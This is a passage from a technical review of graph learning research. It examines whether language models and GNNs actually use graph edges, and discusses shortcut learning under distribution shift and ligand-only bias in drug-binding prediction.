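In GraphLand, a collection of industrial datasets, Bazhenov and colleagues give boosted trees extra features computed from the graph and report the result as a separate baseline. Readers can then compare trees with and without neighbour information, which the usual "feature-only" label on Elliptic prevents.

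The position paper's section on alternative views cites the success of geometric deep learning on three-dimensional objects such as proteins and crystals, rather than defending the graphs the paper criticises. The paper argues that the graph is often secondary in this field, where models commonly connect all atoms within a cutoff distance. This rule is close to the one it criticises for road sensors. Models can therefore predict well with an arbitrary cutoff, at least when they also receive the positions used to compute the edges.

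## Language models given graphs: does removing the edges matter?

In a text-attributed graph, each node carries a text, such as a paper's abstract. A large language model using only these texts is a very strong feature-only model. It can often identify a paper's subject without training on the task, so the citations have less to add. Researchers have still built many systems that also give the model the graph, and several studies have since removed the graph from such systems to see whether the score falls.

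Studies differ in what they removed. Some deleted only the description of how a node's neighbours are connected and kept the neighbours themselves. Others gave the model only the node's own text. Only the second change removes all information about the edges, because a list of a node's neighbours still depends on them.

### Two ways to put a graph into a language model

A language model converts each token of its input, usually a word or part of one, into a vector. A system can describe a graph to the model in words, for example by listing the titles of a node's neighbours, but many systems insert vectors directly instead.

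LLaGA uses a template to arrange a node's surroundings as a tree, with the node at the root, its neighbours below it and their neighbours below them. It then lists the tree's nodes in a fixed order. Each entry in the list combines a vector that summarises one node's text with numbers that mark the node's position in the tree. A small trained network called a projector converts the entries into input tokens for the language model.

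GraphToken passes the graph through a GNN, and a projector turns the GNN's output into a few tokens that go in front of the question. The language model stays frozen. TEA-GLM has the same layout but pretrains the GNN so that its outputs resemble the language model's token vectors.

### Replacing the template or the GNN

Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, tested both designs on six text-attributed graphs with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. They retrained the system for each version of the input. For LLaGA, they compared the structured template with an unordered sample of the node's direct neighbours and with the node's own text alone. For GraphToken, they replaced the GNN with an MLP. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

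| Dataset | Structured template | Unordered neighbours | Own text only | MLP adapter | GCN adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88.1 | 88.6 | 85.4 | 87.1 | 87.6 |
| CiteSeer | 80.3 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| PubMed | 92.6 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 92.2 |
| Amazon Ratings | 41.0 | 41.7 | 40.4 | 40.8 | 40.5 |
| School | 66.4 | 82.0 | 91.1 | 90.2 | 67.9 |
| Roman-Empire | 48.6 | 59.7 | 62.2 | 65.4 | 36.5 |
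| Average of all six | 69.5 | 74.5 | 75.3 | 76.3 | 67.5 |
| Average of the first four | 75.5 | 76.3 | 74.6 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

The School dataset combines the web pages of four universities, including the Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin networks. Xu and colleagues conclude from averages over six datasets that graph structure helps language models little and can hurt their performance.

The averages depend almost entirely on School and Roman-Empire, which account for 97% of the gap between the MLP and GCN adapters. On the other four datasets, the two adapters are nearly tied, and the node's own text has the lowest average of the five inputs.

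Adding unordered neighbours to the node's own text raises accuracy by 3.1 points on Cora and 2.5 points on CiteSeer. On two larger graphs, ogbn-products and ogbn-arxiv, the gains are 3.8 points and about 1 point. Xu and colleagues found no significant difference on these graphs between the structured template and the unordered neighbours, but both inputs use the edges, so the test does not show whether removing them matters. The gains over the node's own text are several times larger than the variation between runs.

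The study shows that the tree and its position markers add almost nothing to a plain list of neighbours. This also holds for link prediction, where the unordered list averaged 83.9% and the tree template 81.8%. In that task, a model could infer a link from the neighbour lists themselves, for example if the two nodes share many neighbours.

### Harmful structure or failed training

The GNN adapters' scores on Roman-Empire vary far more between runs than the MLP's, with standard deviations of 18 points for the GCN, 14 for GAT and 22 for GIN, compared with 0.3 for the MLP. GIN's average of 46.9% could come, for example, from two runs near 60% and one near 21%. An average over three such runs mostly reflects how many of them failed, so it is weak evidence about the value of the edges.

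Two other results also point to a training problem. Adding layers to the adapter made the GNNs less accurate and more erratic but barely affected the MLP. The edges of Roman-Empire are also clearly useful, because the tuned GCN of Luo and colleagues reached 91.3% there without a language model, 26 points above the best score in the table, although the splits differ.

The failure on School is harder to dismiss. The structured template scored between 66% and 71% with Vicuna and with two sizes of Llama 2, and its results varied little between runs. With Llama 2, the unordered neighbours scored about 90%, so the template does seem to lower scores on this dataset. School has only 872 pages, perhaps too few for the system to learn what the extra position markers mean. But when Xu and colleagues changed the encoder that summarises the pages, the template scored 59.5% and the unordered neighbours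 60.2%, so even this gap depends on the encoder.

They also tested the GraphToken design on three sets of molecules, where the bonds matter more than links between web pages might.

| Dataset | MLP | GCN | GIN | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE | 59.0 | 58.8 | 59.0 | 57.5 |
| BBBP | 54.6 | 57.8 | 60.3 | 52.0 |
| HIV | 96.9 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 96.8 |

The MLP's competitive scores, which Xu and colleagues take as support for their view, are weak evidence because these systems had learned very little. On HIV, labelling every molecule inactive would score almost as well as any of them. On the two-class datasets BACE and BBBP, the scores are not far above chance. The only large gap is GIN's 5.7-point lead on BBBP, which favours using the bonds.

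In a further experiment, on how strongly drugs bind to proteins, encoders trained on sequences did as well as encoders trained on structures. This doesn't test the removal of edges either, because the standard text notation for a molecule specifies its bonds, so a sequence encoder still receives them.

### A text-only model that failed on Cora

Petkar, K and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?*, compared GraphToken and TEA-GLM with a text-only baseline called soft prompting. Let t be the node's text, q the question, g the GNN and P the projector, and let ‖ mean placing one sequence after another. GraphToken predicts

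$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{LLM}\big(P(g(A, X)) \,\|\, t \,\|\, q\big)$$

and the soft-prompted model predicts

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{LLM}\big(s \,\|\, t \,\|\, q\big)$$

where s is a set of trained vectors that is the same for every node. It can teach the model the task, but it can't carry any information about a particular node or its neighbours. The accuracies below are for Llama 3 8B, with GraphSAGE as the GNN inside GraphToken.

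| Dataset | Soft-prompted text | GraphToken | Best ordinary GNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv | 76.0 | 75.5 | 73.5 |
| History | 85.0 | 85.9 | 83.2 |
| Computers | 74.3 | 76.1 | 93.9 |
| Photo | 74.9 | 76.6 | 96.5 |
| Cora | 28.7 | 86.7 | 87.3 |
| CiteSeer | 18.2 | 53.2 | 72.3 |

Petkar and colleagues call the first four datasets semantically sufficient, because the text-only model nearly matches GraphToken on them. They call Cora and CiteSeer structurally sufficient, because the GNNs do well there and the text-only model fails.

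The study's term "graph-only" for its GNNs is misleading because they receive node features as well as edges. Their success therefore doesn't show that structure is enough. The study's linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the tokens that the GNN and projector produce, came close to the accuracy of the whole system on Cora and CiteSeer. This suggests that the language model contributed little beyond putting the answer into words. But those tokens also contain the node features, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that structure is enough either.

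The large GNN lead on Computers and Photo may not be real, because the GNNs and the language models may have worked on different data. The language model's question for Photo lists 12 categories, and *LLM as Graph Kernel* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 73.8% for GraphSAGE on a version of Photo with 12 categories. The GNN score on Computers is almost identical to the one Luo and colleagues obtained on the older dataset of that name, which has word counts as features.

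The 28.7% on Cora conflicts with the 85.4% that Xu and colleagues report, although both models receive only the paper's own text. Other studies help show which figure is unusual. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Effectively Leverage Graph Structural Information through Prompts in Text-Attributed Graphs*, asked GPT-3.5 to classify Cora papers without any training. Finkelshtein, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder than Prompts*, did the same with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and also report the score from always naming the most common class. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and Qwen2.5-7B on the papers' texts.

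| Source of the prediction, without edges | Accuracy on Cora |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, soft-prompted | 28.7 |
| Always the commonest class | 29.0 |
| o4-mini, title only, untrained | 64.2 |
| GPT-3.5, title and abstract, untrained | 66.1 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 82.7 |
| Vicuna-7B with trained projector | 85.4 |

An untrained model gets about two thirds of the papers right from their texts, but the soft-prompted model did no better than a constant answer, so its training almost certainly failed. Petkar and colleagues trained on each dataset for a single pass, one example at a time, while Xu and colleagues made five passes over Cora. On Cora's standard split, which has 140 labelled papers, a single pass would give only 140 updates. On ogbn-arxiv, where the soft-prompted model scored 76.0%, it would give tens of thousands.

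Cora and CiteSeer are by far the smallest of the six datasets, at about 3,000 papers each. The split between "structurally sufficient" and "semantically sufficient" datasets may therefore mostly reflect dataset size. The scoring rule adds to the problem because it counts an answer as correct only if it begins with the right class name. A poorly trained model's answers could be scored as wrong for their wording alone.

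A properly trained language model can get most of the achievable score on Cora from the text. The tuned MLP of Katsman and colleagues, which used only word counts, reached 69.4%. Much of the improvement that citations once gave on Cora was evidently due to the old features capturing so little of the text.

### Questions about an invented subway

Petkar and colleagues also built CLEGR, a benchmark meant to require both text and structure. It has 1,000 subway networks, averaging about 27 stations each. Half of the networks come with a total of 22,000 factual questions, such as what music plays at a station. The other half come with 32,248 reasoning questions, such as how many stations lie on the shortest path between two given stations if a passenger avoids dirty ones. The networks are fictional, so a model can't answer from memory.

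The systems with a GNN answered almost all the factual questions but did no better than soft-prompted models on the reasoning questions. Networks about three times as large gave the same result. Petkar and colleagues conclude that these systems make no real use of their graph encoders.

However, the soft-prompted models also received the graph, because every prompt included a full table of stations and another of the connections between them. The comparison therefore tests whether GNN tokens add anything to a written list of edges, and a tie doesn't show whether the edges matter. Many of the questions were designed to be unanswerable without the edges. The comparison lacks a control model that receives the stations but not the connections.

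The GNN was also at a disadvantage on CLEGR because the systems pooled all the station vectors into one summary of the network, which is a poor way to record which stations are connected.

Even so, the extra tokens sometimes helped a little. In a version about computer networks, GraphToken with Llama 3 8B scored 52.3% on the reasoning questions, compared with 48.2% for the soft-prompted model and 47.9% for TEA-GLM. Over five runs, the standard deviation was 1.3 for GraphToken and 2.1 for the soft-prompted model.

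A different way of supplying the edges works better on purely structural questions. *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*, a paper from May 2026, uses the connections between nodes to adjust the model's attention scores, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others. It tested this on GraphQA, a set of questions about graph properties such as cycles and shortest paths, with prompts arranged so that only these adjustments conveyed the connections. Of the three kinds of adjustment, removing one hurt performance badly, removing another had modest effects on some tasks, and removing the third, based on shortest-path distances, made no difference beyond noise. Language models can therefore learn to use edges when the task requires them and the design makes them accessible.

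### Neighbours as extra reading

Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 used the connections among a paper's neighbours or only the neighbours' titles. They kept all the titles in the prompt but changed the description of which papers were linked. In one version, they attached every two-step neighbour to a single randomly chosen direct neighbour. Across three such changes, GPT-3.5's accuracy on ogbn-arxiv fell by an average of 1 point, while a GCN's fell by 10.5. On Cora, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose slightly.

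Given only the title of a Cora paper, GPT-3.5 scored 61.8%. Adding the titles of direct neighbours raised this to 69.6%, and adding the neighbours' known labels raised it to 73.9%. The edges helped by determining which other papers to include.

How much the neighbours help depends on whether the model was trained on the task. Finkelshtein and colleagues gave o4-mini each node's text, with and without the neighbours' texts and known labels. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the text alone and also built RAMP, which uses the same model for message passing. RAMP condenses each node's text into a few summary tokens, then updates each summary using the neighbours' summaries and the node's full text.

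| Dataset | o4-mini, own text | o4-mini, with neighbours | Qwen2.5-7B, own text | RAMP, with neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 64.2 | 83.4 | 82.7 | 84.9 |
| CiteSeer | 68.2 | 69.4 | 74.4 | 74.8 |
| PubMed | 89.2 | 91.8 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 68.1 | 74.3 | 73.0 | 75.4 |
| Photo | 69.8 | 85.8 | 75.1 | 76.2 |

On Cora, the neighbours add 19 points for the untrained model and about 2 for the trained one. On Photo, they add 16 points and 1. An untrained model can identify what a paper or product is about but has not learned how this dataset separates, say, "theory" from "probabilistic methods". The neighbours' labels provide examples, and fine-tuning provides the same information from the training set. The contrast is large on both datasets, but the two studies also used different texts and splits, which may explain part of it.

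Finkelshtein and colleagues also let o4-mini write and run code to query the graph. Its accuracy stayed nearly constant as they deleted edges, provided that either the texts or the known labels remained intact. Once the texts were truncated, deleting edges did affect its accuracy. The model could use either the texts or the edges, and needed the edges only when the texts were poor.

### Scrambling the links on CiteSeer

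Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RAMP depends on having the right neighbours. The results on CiteSeer are:

| Links given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True links | 74.83 |
| True links, neighbours in random order | 74.73 |
| Neighbours swapped among nearby papers | 74.41 |
| No links (the same language model, fine-tuned on text) | 74.35 |
| Links from an unrelated part of the graph | 73.11 |

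When RAMP is given unrelated neighbours, it scores below the text-only model, so it does use the neighbours it receives. Yet it scores only 0.48 points higher with the true links than with no links, a difference of about three papers in a test set of about 665, and each of those two scores comes from a single training run. Zhang and colleagues call these results "definitive", but they are stronger evidence that RAMP uses the links than that it needs them.

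Links are also unlikely to help much on CiteSeer, which has fewer than three per paper. On Cora, the links raise RAMP's score by 2.2 points, but swapping neighbours among nearby papers lowers it by only 0.55. Papers a few citations apart are usually on similar subjects, so RAMP gets most of the benefit from having some nearby papers, much as GPT-3.5 did, and exactly which paper cites which seems to matter little.

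### Region names and brain connections

Roy and Saifuddin (2026), in *Surface Cues Over Structure*, tested the newest models in these experiments. They asked six language models to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) using graphs built from brain scans of 768 people, 280 of whom had the diagnosis. Each graph had 116 brain regions as nodes and 667 edges between regions whose activity rose and fell together. The models received the edges as text that identified the regions by either number or anatomical name.

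Roy and Saifuddin suspected that a region name such as "frontal" might prompt a model to recall published findings about ADHD and ignore the connections. Accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracy for people with ADHD and the accuracy for people without it, so guessing gives 50. The last column shows how often the model named enough of the 20 most connected regions to count as correct when asked for them.

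| Model | Numbered regions | Named regions | Found the hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 51.3 | 49.7 | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.7 | 49.3 | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.1 | 50.0 | 15.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0 | 51.6 | 3.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 51.2 | 46.0 | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.9 | 51.1 | 0.0% |

No model could diagnose ADHD under either condition. Names often changed how readily a model answered "ADHD", but the direction varied by model. This is good evidence that the diagnoses didn't track the connections and weaker evidence that names drove them. The study compared the models with a baseline that always gives the same answer, not with a classifier trained on the same graphs, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the failure is due to the models and how much to a weak signal in the scans.

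Roy and Saifuddin then replaced some of the hubs in the model's input, choosing either regions from networks associated with ADHD or regions at random. Some models changed their answers often, Qwen3 in up to 74% of cases, but whether the regions were ADHD-associated or random made a significant difference in only 5 of 36 comparisons.

GPT-5.6-Luna could nevertheless read the graph well. It identified the hubs for 593 of the 768 people, while Llama-3.1-8B identified them for none. The older studies that trained systems with and without edges used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and none made that comparison with a model as recent as GPT-5.6-Luna. Their finding that the arrangement of the edges adds little may therefore not carry over to newer models.

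### Table names and graph tools

The tables in a company's data warehouse refer to and draw data from one another, so they form a graph. Ahmed and Sakar (2026) wrote 1,046 questions about such graphs for *DW-Bench*, such as which tables a change to the customer table would affect. They computed every answer from the edges. To test whether models rely on table names, they replaced each name with a label such as "Table_A".

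| How the model works | Gemini 2.5 Flash, real names | Renamed | DeepSeek-V3, real names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design as text | 71.8 | 56.8 | 68.4 | 40.5 |
| Graph tools | 91.2 | 87.8 | 91.4 | 87.2 |
| Writes and runs code | 87.1 | 79.5 | 83.4 | 84.0 |

The full text still listed every connection after the renaming, so a model that followed the connections should have lost little. The drops of 15 and 28 points suggest that both models had relied partly on table names to infer which tables were related. Some of the loss may have occurred because dozens of labels that differ by one letter are easy to confuse.

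With tools, the models lost only 3 to 4 points, as did Qwen2.5-72B. They seem to have depended on the edges and hardly at all on the names, but the tools followed the edges for them. A model only had to choose the right tool, such as one that finds a shortest path, and give it two names. Tools helped less when a question required combining several steps. Models with tools scored about 60% on the hardest questions and averaged 12% on questions that combined both kinds of connection.

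### Benchmark texts in the pretraining data

Cora, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv were public long before current language models were trained, so the models may have memorised some of the papers and their categories, which would raise the text-only scores. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Learning on Graphs* (2023) found that the accuracy of a model without fine-tuning on ogbn-arxiv ranged from 48.5% to 74.5%, depending on how the labels were written in the prompt. Huang and colleagues cite this result as a reason to suspect leaked test data. It could also mean that the model learned arXiv's category system but can apply it only when the labels are written in certain forms.

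To check whether GPT-3.5 had memorised the labels in ogbn-arxiv, Huang and colleagues built a similar dataset from papers published in 2023, after the model's training data ended. Given titles and abstracts, GPT-3.5 scored 74.0% on ogbn-arxiv and 73.5% on the new papers. A GCN, which can't have memorised anything from the web, fell from 75.4% to 70.3%, so the new papers were probably no easier. Llama 2 7B fell slightly more than the GCN. This is fairly good evidence that memorised labels did not explain GPT-3.5's score.

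Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the risk of contamination in their own results and argue that it affects RAMP and the text-only model equally, since both use Qwen2.5-7B. But even equal contamination would make the edges look less useful than they are, because a model that has already memorized a paper's category gains nothing from the paper's neighbours.

Neighbours helped GPT-3.5 slightly less on the 2023 papers, which it was not trained on, than on ogbn-arxiv. With titles and abstracts, the best prompt with neighbours added 1.1 points on ogbn-arxiv and 0.3 on the 2023 papers, and with titles alone it added 4.5 and 4.1. This suggests that memory of the ogbn-arxiv papers was not hiding the value of the edges. Newer models were probably trained on the 2023 papers, so testing those models the same way would require a newer set.

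## Performance outside the test set: shifted data and drug binding

A random split can't expose a shortcut, because the accidental correlation behind it normally appears in the test data too.

Suppose a model can predict a two-class label from a node feature or from a rule based on the edges. The feature agrees with the label 95% of the time in the collected data but only 50% of the time after deployment, which is no better than guessing. The edge rule is right 85% of the time in both.

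| Rule | Random test split | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the feature | 95% | 50% |
| Follow the edges | 85% | 85% |

Combining the feature and the edges doesn't help. If their errors are independent, their predictions differ on about 370 of 2,000 test cases, and the feature is right in 285 of those. The most accurate model on this test therefore uses the feature's prediction whenever the two differ. After deployment they differ on 1,000 of 2,000 cases, and the edges are right in 850 of those. A larger random test set would only measure the 95% test accuracy more precisely.

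The feature is a worse predictor than the edges only if it agrees with the label less than 85% of the time. If agreement stayed at 90%, relying on the feature would still be more accurate, and ignoring the edges would do no harm. The training data can't show whether agreement will fall below 85%.

A shifted test set also reveals a shortcut only if the shift makes that shortcut fail. For example, the network that predicted reachability from path length passed a test on graphs far larger than its training graphs.

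### Covariate and concept shift

Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, built controlled shifts into 11 graph datasets. They distinguish two kinds, where X is the whole input (features and edges) and y is the label:

$$\text{covariate shift: } P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X), \quad P_{\text{train}}(y \mid X) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid X)$$

$$\text{concept shift: } P_{\text{train}}(y \mid X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(y \mid X)$$

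Gui and colleagues illustrate the difference between covariate shift and concept shift with coloured digits. Each graph is a handwritten digit cut into small patches, in a colour the researchers choose. In the covariate shift, colour is unrelated to the digit, but the test digits have a colour that never occurs in training. In the concept shift, each of ten colours goes mostly with one digit in training and with no particular digit in the test set. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a concept shift also changes the mix of inputs somewhat.

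The table gives results for ordinarily trained GNNs. Scores are accuracies, except for HIV (AUC).

| Dataset and what shifts | Kind of shift | Unshifted test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour | Covariate | 78.0 | 28.6 |
| Digits, colour | Concept | 90.0 | 42.9 |
| HIV, size of molecule | Concept | 88.1 | 63.3 |
| ogbn-arxiv, number of citation links | Covariate | 77.5 | 58.9 |
| ogbn-arxiv, year | Covariate | 72.7 | 71.1 |
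| Cora, variety of words in a paper | Concept | 66.1 | 64.6 |

The concept shift on the digits is a clear case of a shortcut causing a failure, because the researchers planted the correlation between colour and digit themselves and knew what they had removed. The same kind of network scored 77.3% on a version with no shift. Compared with that baseline, the planted colours raised its ordinary score by about 13 points and lowered its score by about 34 once they stopped matching the digits.

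The covariate shift lowered the score even more, by about 49 points, although colour had never predicted the digit and there was no shortcut to learn. The network performed poorly on an unfamiliar colour. A large drop on shifted data therefore doesn't prove that a model learned a shortcut. The shifted examples may also sometimes be harder for any model. When ogbn-arxiv is split by number of links, the unshifted score is 77.5%, compared with 73.0% for a random split, which suggests that the training papers were easier.

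The year of publication made little difference to the GCN's performance on ogbn-arxiv. The words and citations it relied on, in whatever mixture, stayed predictive, and there is no sign of harm to correct. *GOOD* compares only GNNs, so its results on real data don't show how much of any loss came from the features and how much from the edges.

The HIV score under the size shift depended heavily on the validation data. It was 44.8 when Gui and colleagues picked the stage of training that did best on unshifted validation molecules, and 63.3 when they used a shifted validation set instead. A random split can therefore mislead researchers both when they choose a model and when they report its score.

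Nine methods designed to handle shifts mostly did about as well as ordinary training. On the digits under concept shift, the best scored 43.3%, compared with 42.9% for ordinary training. DIR, which tries to isolate the part of each graph that causes the label, raised the shifted HIV score from 63.3 to 72.6 but lowered the unshifted score from 88.1 to 79.2. On the same dataset with a covariate shift in size, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Gui and colleagues conclude that current methods can help, "but not significantly".

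*Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that a pure shift of either kind requires synthetic data or artificial features added to real data. It instead divides the nodes of an existing dataset by their structural properties, which works on any graph. This method doesn't separate the two kinds of shift, so a drop in score is harder to interpret.

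### Correcting a model through its explanations

Gui and colleagues knew which correlation they had planted, but with real data someone first has to find it. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) propose looking for shortcuts in explanations of a model's predictions. Their method, XIGL, computes how strongly each node influenced a prediction, has an expert mark the nodes that should have mattered, and trains the network further on these corrections.

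The explanation is an input gradient $s_j$, which measures how much the output would change if node j's features changed slightly. With $e_j = 1$ for nodes that the expert marks as relevant and 0 for the rest, XIGL adds this penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\lambda \, \frac{\sum_j (1 - e_j)\, s_j^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

The fraction is the share of the total squared gradient that falls on irrelevant nodes, and λ sets its weight. If a misleading coloured node has a gradient of 3 and two relevant nodes each have a gradient of 1, the share is 9/11, or 0.82. Without the denominator, the network could lower the penalty by shrinking every gradient, including those of the relevant nodes.

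Younesian and colleagues tested this on two datasets with planted shortcuts. In ER-color, the label of each of 1,000 random graphs depends on which of two small patterns of nodes it contains. The training graphs also contain a purple node for one label or a cyan node for the other, but the test graphs contain neither. In CPatchMNIST, coloured patches match the digit in training but are random in the test set. The table gives test accuracy without the corrections and with corrections for every training graph, with standard deviations over five runs.

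| Network | ER-color, none | ER-color, corrected | CPatchMNIST, none | CPatchMNIST, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4 (11.4) | 71.2 (20.7) | 26.3 (12.6) | 30.6 (2.9) |
| GIN | 52.9 (4.2) | 74.2 (21.2) | 0.2 (0.1) | 33.4 (1.1) |
| GraphSAGE | 56.8 (14.2) | 70.5 (17.8) | 31.5 (6.9) | 30.7 (1.9) |
| GAT | 50.9 (4.2) | 74.3 (18.7) | 22.6 (3.9) | 25.3 (9.4) |

On ER-color, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the uncorrected networks had learned little beyond the colours. The corrections helped on average, but a mean of 74% with a standard deviation of around 20 points would fit some runs nearly solving the task and others staying close to guessing. The GCN's gain of 11 points is about as large as its standard error.

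GIN's 0.2% accuracy on CPatchMNIST is strangely low, since even a network that used only the colours should get about 10% right with random colours and ten digits. The figure may be a proportion entered in a column of percentages, in which case GIN started at 20% and gained 13 points, not 33.

Marking the relevant nodes in every graph would take an expert a long time, so XIGL can also choose which graphs to show the expert. One strategy picks graphs whose explanation concentrates on very few nodes, on the theory that networks rely on simple shortcuts with great confidence. On ER-color, this reduced the number of training graphs to mark from 700 to 110. Younesian and colleagues call it their most consistent strategy, but it beat a random choice of graphs in only four of eight comparisons. On ER-color, it beat random choice only with the GCN (64.0% against 58.1%), and it scored 50.1% with GAT.

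The corrections in these experiments came from the known answer, not from a person, so the results show how XIGL performs with an expert who never makes a mistake. The researchers also turned off early stopping, which would have ended training before the networks settled fully on the shortcut. They did this to make the problem visible, but it leaves open how much XIGL adds to a well-chosen stopping point. The results from *GOOD* suggest that choosing the right stage of training can improve performance a lot.

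### Recurring subgraphs under heterophily

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts*, use explanations to argue that small patterns of edges that recur across a graph, such as rings or grids, act as shortcuts. Recognising a ring gives the right answer when its nodes all share a label, as they might in a homophilous graph, but misleads the model when the nodes have several labels, as they might under heterophily.

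They took four synthetic graphs in which such patterns determine the labels, then gradually relabelled nodes so that their labels differed from their neighbours' labels. On the graph with rings, a GCN's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 54.5% as the share of edges joining nodes with different labels rose from about 10% to 50%. An explanation method called PGExplainer indicated that the GCN still relied on the rings when its predictions were wrong.

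I would expect this drop even without a shortcut.

Every node in these graphs has the same features, so a message-passing GNN has to give the same answer for all six nodes in an isolated ring. If relabelling leaves three nodes with each label, it can get at most half of them right. The relabelling removed the information that the networks needed. The networks did badly even on the ordinary test, and the experiment had no shifted test, so they did not behave like shortcut learners, which score well on an ordinary test and fail on a shifted one.

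The proposed remedy, CD-GNN, trains two GNNs side by side. Learned masks divide each node's neighbourhood into a "shortcut" part and a "causal" part. The shortcut network concentrates on examples it already finds easy, and the causal network gives each example the weight

$$W = \frac{L_s}{L_s + L_c}$$

where $L_s$ and $L_c$ are the two networks' losses on it. If the shortcut network does badly on a node ($L_s = 2$) and the causal network does fairly well ($L_c = 0.5$), the weight is 0.8. If the losses are 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.1. Further terms push the two networks' representations to be independent. All this assumes that whatever is easy to learn is spurious, which is wrong whenever the true cause is also the easiest clue.

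CD-GNN had the highest accuracy on six of seven real datasets. Its largest leads over the next best model were on Squirrel (59.0% against 50.2%) and Chameleon (67.6% against 63.0%). But the node counts show that these are the original versions of the two datasets, which contain many duplicated articles with identical neighbours. Recurring subgraphs leak the test labels there, so a method that gains accuracy on these datasets may be using recurring patterns better rather than ignoring them.

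The other gains are smaller or come from comparisons with weak baselines. On Questions, CD-GNN scored 97.20%, while five of the baselines scored exactly 97.18% in every run, as they would if they all gave every node the same answer. On Roman-Empire, CD-GNN reached 65.9%, far below the 91.3% of Luo and colleagues' tuned GCN, though the two were tested on different splits. The method also needs two networks, and the basic form of its independence term compares every pair of nodes, about 2.4 billion pairs on Questions.

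### Whether an explanation can identify a shortcut

PGExplainer highlighted the ring both when the GCN was right and when it was wrong. At best, an explanation shows what a model relied on. Deciding whether that is a shortcut requires knowledge of the task, which in the XIGL experiments came from the known answer.

An explanation can also be wrong about the model. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, but a network's response to a strong signal may level off. For example, the gradient of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is practically zero at x = 100, the value of the misleading colours in ER-color, yet removing the colour would halve the output. A gradient-based explanation of such a network could therefore make the most important node look irrelevant.

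A network trained against the explanation might also learn to have small gradients on the marked nodes while still depending on them. Younesian and colleagues concede that corrections may not help if the explanation doesn't capture the model's reasoning. Their better evidence is the accuracy on graphs without the planted colours. On real data, the equivalent check is to remove or replace the suspected nodes and see whether the predictions change.

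### Predicting binding from the drug alone

The most thoroughly studied real case is in drug discovery. A drug usually works by binding to a protein, and the small molecule that binds is called a ligand. The task is to predict binding strength from the three-dimensional structure of the protein and ligand together, known as a complex. Binding strength is usually given as pK, a logarithmic scale on which one unit means a tenfold difference.

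Most models of binding strength train on PDBbind, a database of about 19,000 protein-ligand complexes with measured binding strengths, and many papers report results on CASF-2016, a set of 285 complexes. Binding depends on how the ligand fits the protein, so the edges that should matter are the contacts between the two. A model that receives only the ligand still has the bonds inside it, but must predict the same binding strength for that ligand with every protein.

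Yang, Shen and Huang (2020), in *Predicting or Pretending*, found that a neural network did about as well on PDBbind with the ligands alone as with whole protein-ligand complexes. Volkov, Turk and colleagues (2022), in *On the Frustration to Predict Binding Affinities from Protein-Ligand Structures*, used GNNs to separate the sources of information. They built one graph for the ligand, one for the protein's binding site and one for the contacts between them, then trained the same kind of network on each graph and on their combinations.

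*Design and application of deep learning methods to structure-based drug design* (Volkov, 2023) gives the full results. The two test sets contain 257 complexes from the usual benchmark and 3,386 newer ones. R is the correlation between predicted and measured binding strength, and the error is the root-mean-square error in pK units.

| Input | R, benchmark | Error, benchmark | R, newer | Error, newer |
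|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 0.725 | 1.569 | 0.570 | 1.528 |
| Ligand | 0.749 | 1.567 | 0.611 | 1.455 |
| Contacts | 0.687 | 1.605 | 0.538 | 1.563 |
| Protein and ligand | 0.812 | 1.553 | 0.645 | 1.512 |
| All three | 0.813 | 1.511 | 0.652 | 1.481 |
| Average of the five most similar ligands | 0.663 | 1.624 | 0.509 | 1.641 |

Adding the contacts to the other two graphs raised the correlation on the benchmark by 0.001. The method in the last row uses no neural network and averages the binding strengths of the five training ligands most similar to the new one. Volkov and colleagues infer that much of what the networks do is memorization.

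The table shows that a model can score well without the contacts, but not that the combined network didn't use them or that memorization caused the lower correlations on newer complexes. On those complexes, the correlation fell by 0.149 for the contacts-only network and by 0.138 for the ligand-only network, so the drop was no larger for the model that had only the drug to rely on.

The ligand-only network had a slightly lower error on the newer complexes than the network with all three graphs. Relying on the ligand did no harm in predicting binding strengths for new entries of this kind, because the ligand's features stayed predictive. But the same model would be useless for deciding which of several proteins a given drug will bind.

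Volkov and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by deleting training complexes that ligand-only or protein-only models predicted easily. This cut the training set from 9,662 complexes to 4,635, but accuracy barely changed and the ligand-only model did as well as before. They suggest training on only the contacts between protein and ligand, so that a network can't use the full description of either molecule. Predictions from these contact graphs improved when the graphs included contacts at distances up to 6 ångströms instead of about 4.

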